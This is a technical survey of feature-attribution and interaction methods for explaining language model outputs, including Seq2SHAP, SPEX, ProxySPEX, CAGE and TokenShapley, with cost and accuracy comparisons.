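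*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied MExGen to three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each SQuAD question, it scored the sentences of the passage, then the words in the highest-scoring sentence. For a passage of 20 sentences with 25 words each, this requires 45 scores instead of 500. However, two words with opposite effects may give their sentence a score near zero, and then neither word is scored.

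*AttriBoT* adds a way to narrow the search with less computation. A smaller language model scores all the sources, and the large model then examines only the top fraction. Changing the size of the small model or the fraction it passes on adjusts the balance between accuracy and speed.

### A network that predicts the scores

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that a surrogate like ContextCite's has to be fitted again, with several masked runs, for every new example. FastSHAP avoids this by training a network to predict Shapley values, but it assumes that all inputs have the same length. In November 2026, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues introduced Seq2SHAP, which handles inputs of varying length. They use it to compute their bias score, which measures how far a model's answer about an image follows the text alone.

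Seq2SHAP feeds the model's internal state for each token at a middle layer into a small transformer, which outputs one score per token. To create the training targets, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues ran the model on 512 coalitions for each of about 9,760 training examples, roughly 5 million runs in total, and solved KernelSHAP's regression for each example. They then trained the transformer to reproduce the solutions.

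The test of Seq2SHAP used Qwen3-VL-8B with 64 questions from POPE, a dataset Seq2SHAP had not trained on, and 84 held-out pictures that contradict common sense. The table gives the correlation between each method's bias scores and those from KernelSHAP with 1,500 runs.

| Method | Model runs | Seconds | POPE | Contradictory pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,500 | 23.37 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
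| KernelSHAP | 200 | 3.30 | 0.9940 | 0.9955 |
| Seq2SHAP | 2 | 0.13 | 0.9887 | 0.9914 |

Seq2SHAP is about 180 times faster than the reference and almost as accurate as KernelSHAP with 200 runs. But training it takes as many model runs as about 25,000 KernelSHAP explanations at 200 runs each, so it is worthwhile only for users who need a large number of explanations. The POPE result is more reliable than the result on the 84 pictures, because the researchers also used those pictures to choose the final version of the network.

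A bias score averages over many features, so errors in the individual attributions can cancel out. The researchers tested the attributions more directly by checking them against the Shapley axioms on 32 held-out examples with 802 features in total. In the table, the gaps for null players and symmetry are in standard deviations of the attributions within one example.

| Check | KernelSHAP, 1,500 runs | Seq2SHAP |
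|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: gap as a share of the total | 0.11 | 0.0000001 |
| Null player: average size of score | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Symmetry: average difference within a pair | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Seq2SHAP passes the efficiency check by construction, because it corrects its total as FastSHAP does. The null player check covered only the five features that had almost no effect in the coalitions tested. A looser threshold gave 22 features, and the two methods scored 0.28 and 0.29.

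The symmetry check compared 38 pairs of features with nearly equal contributions. Exact Shapley values would show only a small gap within each pair, so KernelSHAP's larger gap probably reflects sampling noise. Seq2SHAP's smaller gap may only mean that the network gives similar tokens similar scores. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues didn't test additivity, because they would have had to train a separate network for each value function.

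### What one number per word hides

Even exact Shapley values give only one number per word. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Here are invented sentiment scores for hiding "never", "fails" or both, while keeping the other words.

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "never" | −2 |
| "fails" | −2 |
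| both | 4 |

Each word alone lowers the score by 2, but the two words together raise it by 4. Their separate effects add up to −4, so the interaction contributes 8 points.

Each word's Shapley value is the average of −2 and 6, which is 2. Both words therefore look mildly positive, although deleting either one would turn praise into criticism. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they explained a sentiment model. Methods that assign each word a single score rated both "never" and "fails" as positive.

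A formula with a separate term for the pair describes the scores exactly. Let s be 1 when a word is present and −1 when it is hidden. Then

score = s₁ + s₂ + 2 · s₁ · s₂.

The last term has no effect on the Shapley values. Without it, the scores would be −2, 0, 0 and 2, and each word's Shapley value would still be 2. Kang and colleagues show that in any formula of this kind, only terms with an odd number of words contribute to Shapley values.

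To measure how much a formula captures, they use R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the formula predicts. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse than that. In this example, s₁ + s₂ alone has an R² of only 1/3.

### How SPEX finds groups of words

A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs of words and more than 8 trillion groups of five, which is too many to fit a term for every group. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and uses masks designed to identify them.

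SPEX starts with three batches of 256 masks. Each word has its own random pattern of being present or hidden across the masks. SPEX computes 256 totals from each batch's outputs, and each coefficient in the formula contributes to exactly one total per batch. Since few coefficients are large, many totals contain just one large coefficient.

SPEX then identifies which words that coefficient belongs to. It repeats the batch with a chosen set of words flipped, so that present words in the set become hidden and hidden ones become present. A term changes sign if an odd number of its words are in the flipped set. If seven words are numbered 1 to 7 in binary, three flipped sets, one for each binary digit, are enough to identify any single word by its pattern of sign changes. To identify groups, SPEX uses more flipped sets, taken from an error-correcting code of the kind that repairs damaged digital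 messages. Small terms can disturb some of the signs, but at the usual setting SPEX can still identify a pair when three signs are wrong.

To fit the function, SPEX subtracts each term it identifies from the totals and searches them again. This can reveal terms that shared a total with a larger one.

The result is a short formula that shows which words and groups of words matter, with a coefficient for each. The same formula can also be used to calculate Shapley or Banzhaf values without running the model again.

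At the standard setting, SPEX needs 27,648 model runs for a text of 64 words and 43,008 for texts of 974 to 1,992 words. It makes little sense for very short inputs, because its setting for 8 to 11 features uses 16,128 runs, while 11 features have only 2,048 coalitions.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a small DistilBERT classifier's outputs for 160 film reviews. They also tested it on Llama-3.2-3B's answers to 100 questions from DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, and 100 from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. Each method learned from the same number of masks, then predicted the output for 10,000 random masks per example. The linear fit in the table uses Banzhaf values.

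| Input | SPEX | Linear fit | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP's negative scores make it look worse than it is, because the test masks hide about half of the features, while KernelSHAP's regression gives most weight to inputs with almost none or almost all of them hidden. Kang and colleagues note that Shapley values are meant to divide a total among the features, not to predict the model's output on masked inputs.

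The gap between SPEX and the linear fit is a better measure of how much the interactions matter. It is large for short reviews and short DROP passages, but only 0.04 for DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, where SPEX misses more than half of the variation. On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, a method that fits every group of up to three sentences reaches an R² of 0.72, higher than SPEX, but it becomes too slow as inputs get longer.

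The test is a weak check on explanations of a complete prompt, because a formula can predict the model's outputs well on half-hidden texts and still give the wrong effect for deleting one word from the full text.

### ProxySPEX and a cheaper search

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by using a pattern they found in SPEX's results. When a large group matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. They took the largest terms for 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning, and removed one word or image patch at a time from each group. On average, over 80% of these subgroups were also among the largest terms. The formula for "never fails" has this structure, since it has a term for each word as well as one for the pair.

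ProxySPEX draws masks uniformly at random and fits boosted trees to the model's outputs. It then converts the trees exactly into a formula like SPEX's and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough in the two tasks where the researchers checked. ProxySPEX can also refit the coefficients of these terms to the original outputs.

Trees suit this pattern because they add one word at a time. A tree might first split on "never" and then, within each branch, on "fails". If the score were only s₁ · s₂, neither word would have any effect on average, so splitting on either one first would not improve the fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do poorly when groups matter but their subgroups don't.

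ProxySPEX was tested on 20 film reviews, 50 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP, and 50 captioned images. Llama models answered the questions, although the paper's main text and appendix name different versions. For an input of n parts, the number of model runs was 2 to 8 times n log₂ n, or 768 to 3,072 runs for 64 sentences.

On 1,000 unseen masks per example, ProxySPEX predicted the output roughly 15% to 25% better than a Lasso model fit to the same runs. SPEX was competitive with Lasso only at the larger budgets. Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of this comparison because its R² was below zero in the earlier tests.

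ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, but it was only about three times faster for the review classifier and five times faster for the image model.

### When groups change the explanation

Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, about an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The prompt also mentions that pulling it may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model wrongly answered "False" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever.

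SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two appearances of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both appearances of "trolley". This suggests that the model recognized the familiar puzzle and gave its usual answer. SHAP's scores fit that explanation but don't suggest it. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" and "lever" with "switch" would be a simple further test.

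Llama-3.2-3B was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching, and when the researchers removed that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. The improvement supports SPEX's result, though deleting each sentence in turn would have found the same sentence with far fewer runs.

Groups can also show that a model combines evidence. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-sentence interaction was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. In a photograph of a dog with a basketball, the dog and the ball had a positive interaction for the answer "A dog playing with a basketball". Different parts of the dog had negative interactions with each other, which indicates redundancy.

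The extra interaction terms matter less when a linear fit predicts masked outputs almost as well, as it did for the longer DROP passages. They also make an explanation harder to read, which both papers list as a limitation. SPEX's formulas had between 36 and 370 terms on average, depending on the task and length.

### Influence through written reasoning

Masking the prompt but keeping the model's written reasoning does not measure any influence the prompt has on the answer through that reasoning. CAGE, which Walker and Ewetz introduced in December 2025, includes this indirect influence.

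CAGE stores the direct influences in a matrix A, where each row shows how much one sentence depends on each earlier sentence. The total influence is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. A² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, A³ the influence that passes through two, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones. In the problem about Ana's apples, A² supplies the quarter shares for the two sentences that the direct scores miss.

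Walker and Ewetz measured coverage on maths questions and also ran deletion tests on three datasets. These are the areas under the deletion curve (lower is better) when they measured direct influence by masking sentences.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths questions | 0.285 | 0.221 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| MorehopQA (several facts and reasoning steps) | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |
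| Facts (repeating claims from a list) | 0.245 | 0.227 | 0.207 | 0.159 |

Walker and Ewetz repeated the comparison with four other ways of measuring direct influence, with two smaller models on the maths questions, and with a second version of the test. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on maths and 11% on the other two datasets. Some gains were tiny, such as a fall from 0.185 to 0.184. They didn't compare CAGE with surrogate methods such as ContextCite.

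CAGE's results need careful interpretation, as one example from the Facts dataset shows. The model had listed three of five claims, and the researchers used CAGE to explain its second and third choices. CAGE also gave credit to the claim listed first. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model was keeping track of its earlier choices to avoid repeating them. But CAGE would also credit that claim even if the first sentence only set the format for the next two.

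The rescaling causes a similar problem. CAGE applies it even to a sentence that the model wrote almost entirely from memory, so weak dependence on the prompt can look strong.

Long reasoning also increases the number of model runs. Masking each sentence of a 10-sentence prompt takes 11 runs, including one with nothing hidden. If the model writes 100 sentences, CAGE has to mask those too, which brings the total to about 110. An analyst also needs to see the reasoning, so CAGE won't work with a service that hides it.

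### Exact values for a different predictor

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values for every token of a long context. This is possible because it replaces the language model with a nearest-neighbor predictor. To predict a word in the answer, the predictor finds places in the context where the preceding text is similar and takes a vote among the words that follow. The value function is 1 if the vote produces the answer's word and 0 otherwise.

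Suppose the answer contains "2004", and three places in the context resemble the text before it. The closest continues with "2004", the next with "2005" and the most distant with "2004". If the prediction depends only on the closest available place, their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. An algorithm can compute such values without sampling coalitions, in time proportional to the square of the number of tokens.

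Xiao and colleagues report that accuracy at attributing single tokens rose by 11–23% on two datasets, Verifiability-Granular and QuoteSum. The method also got a perfect score on a test of looking up values by their keys. This makes it useful for finding a passage that supports a number or a name.

But TokenShapley's values are exact only for the nearest-neighbor predictor. If a language model had already learned the date in training, TokenShapley would still credit a matching passage, even though removing that passage might not change the model's answer.

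### Cost, agreement and access

These are the numbers of model runs for one explanation in the experiments above.

| Method | Input | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2SHAP | about 25 features | 2, after about 5 million for training |
| KernelSHAP | about 25 features | 200 to 1,500 |
| ProxySPEX | 64 sentences | 768 to 3,072 |
| SPEX | 64 sentences | 27,648 |

With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the SPEX explanation would process about 55 million tokens.

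Summary scores are more repeatable than the attributions behind them. KernelSHAP's bias scores from 200 and 1,500 runs correlated above 0.99. But even with 1,500 runs, features with nearly equal contributions differed by 0.41 standard deviations in the symmetry check, so the score of a single word is much less certain.

The choice of method can matter more than sampling noise, and a method that works on one model may fail on another from the same family. In Walker and Ewetz's coverage test, Integrated Gradients with CAGE scored highest of five methods on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model (0.635) but lowest on the 8-billion-parameter model (0.151).

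Many commercial services return text without probabilities. ContextCite and SPEX, as tested, can't run on such a service because they need the model's probability for an answer. An analyst could estimate the probability of a one-word answer by asking repeatedly, but this takes many calls. If the true probability is 0.5, 100 answers per mask give a standard error of 0.05, and 1,000 masks would take 100,000 calls. Naudot and colleagues instead scored new answers by their similarity to the original, which takes fewer calls.

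*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* moves most of this work into training. Its surrogate is trained on prompts and answers to give real pairs a lower score, called energy, than mismatched pairs. A second network is then trained to select a few prompt sentences that fit a chosen answer sentence, so that the remaining sentences fit it poorly. After training, this network produces explanations without calling the commercial model.

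The paper calls its attributions observational, not causal. The network will probably select a prompt sentence that the answer repeats, even if the model would have answered the same way without that sentence. An auditor can check whether the selected sentences affected the answer by deleting them and resubmitting the prompt a few times.
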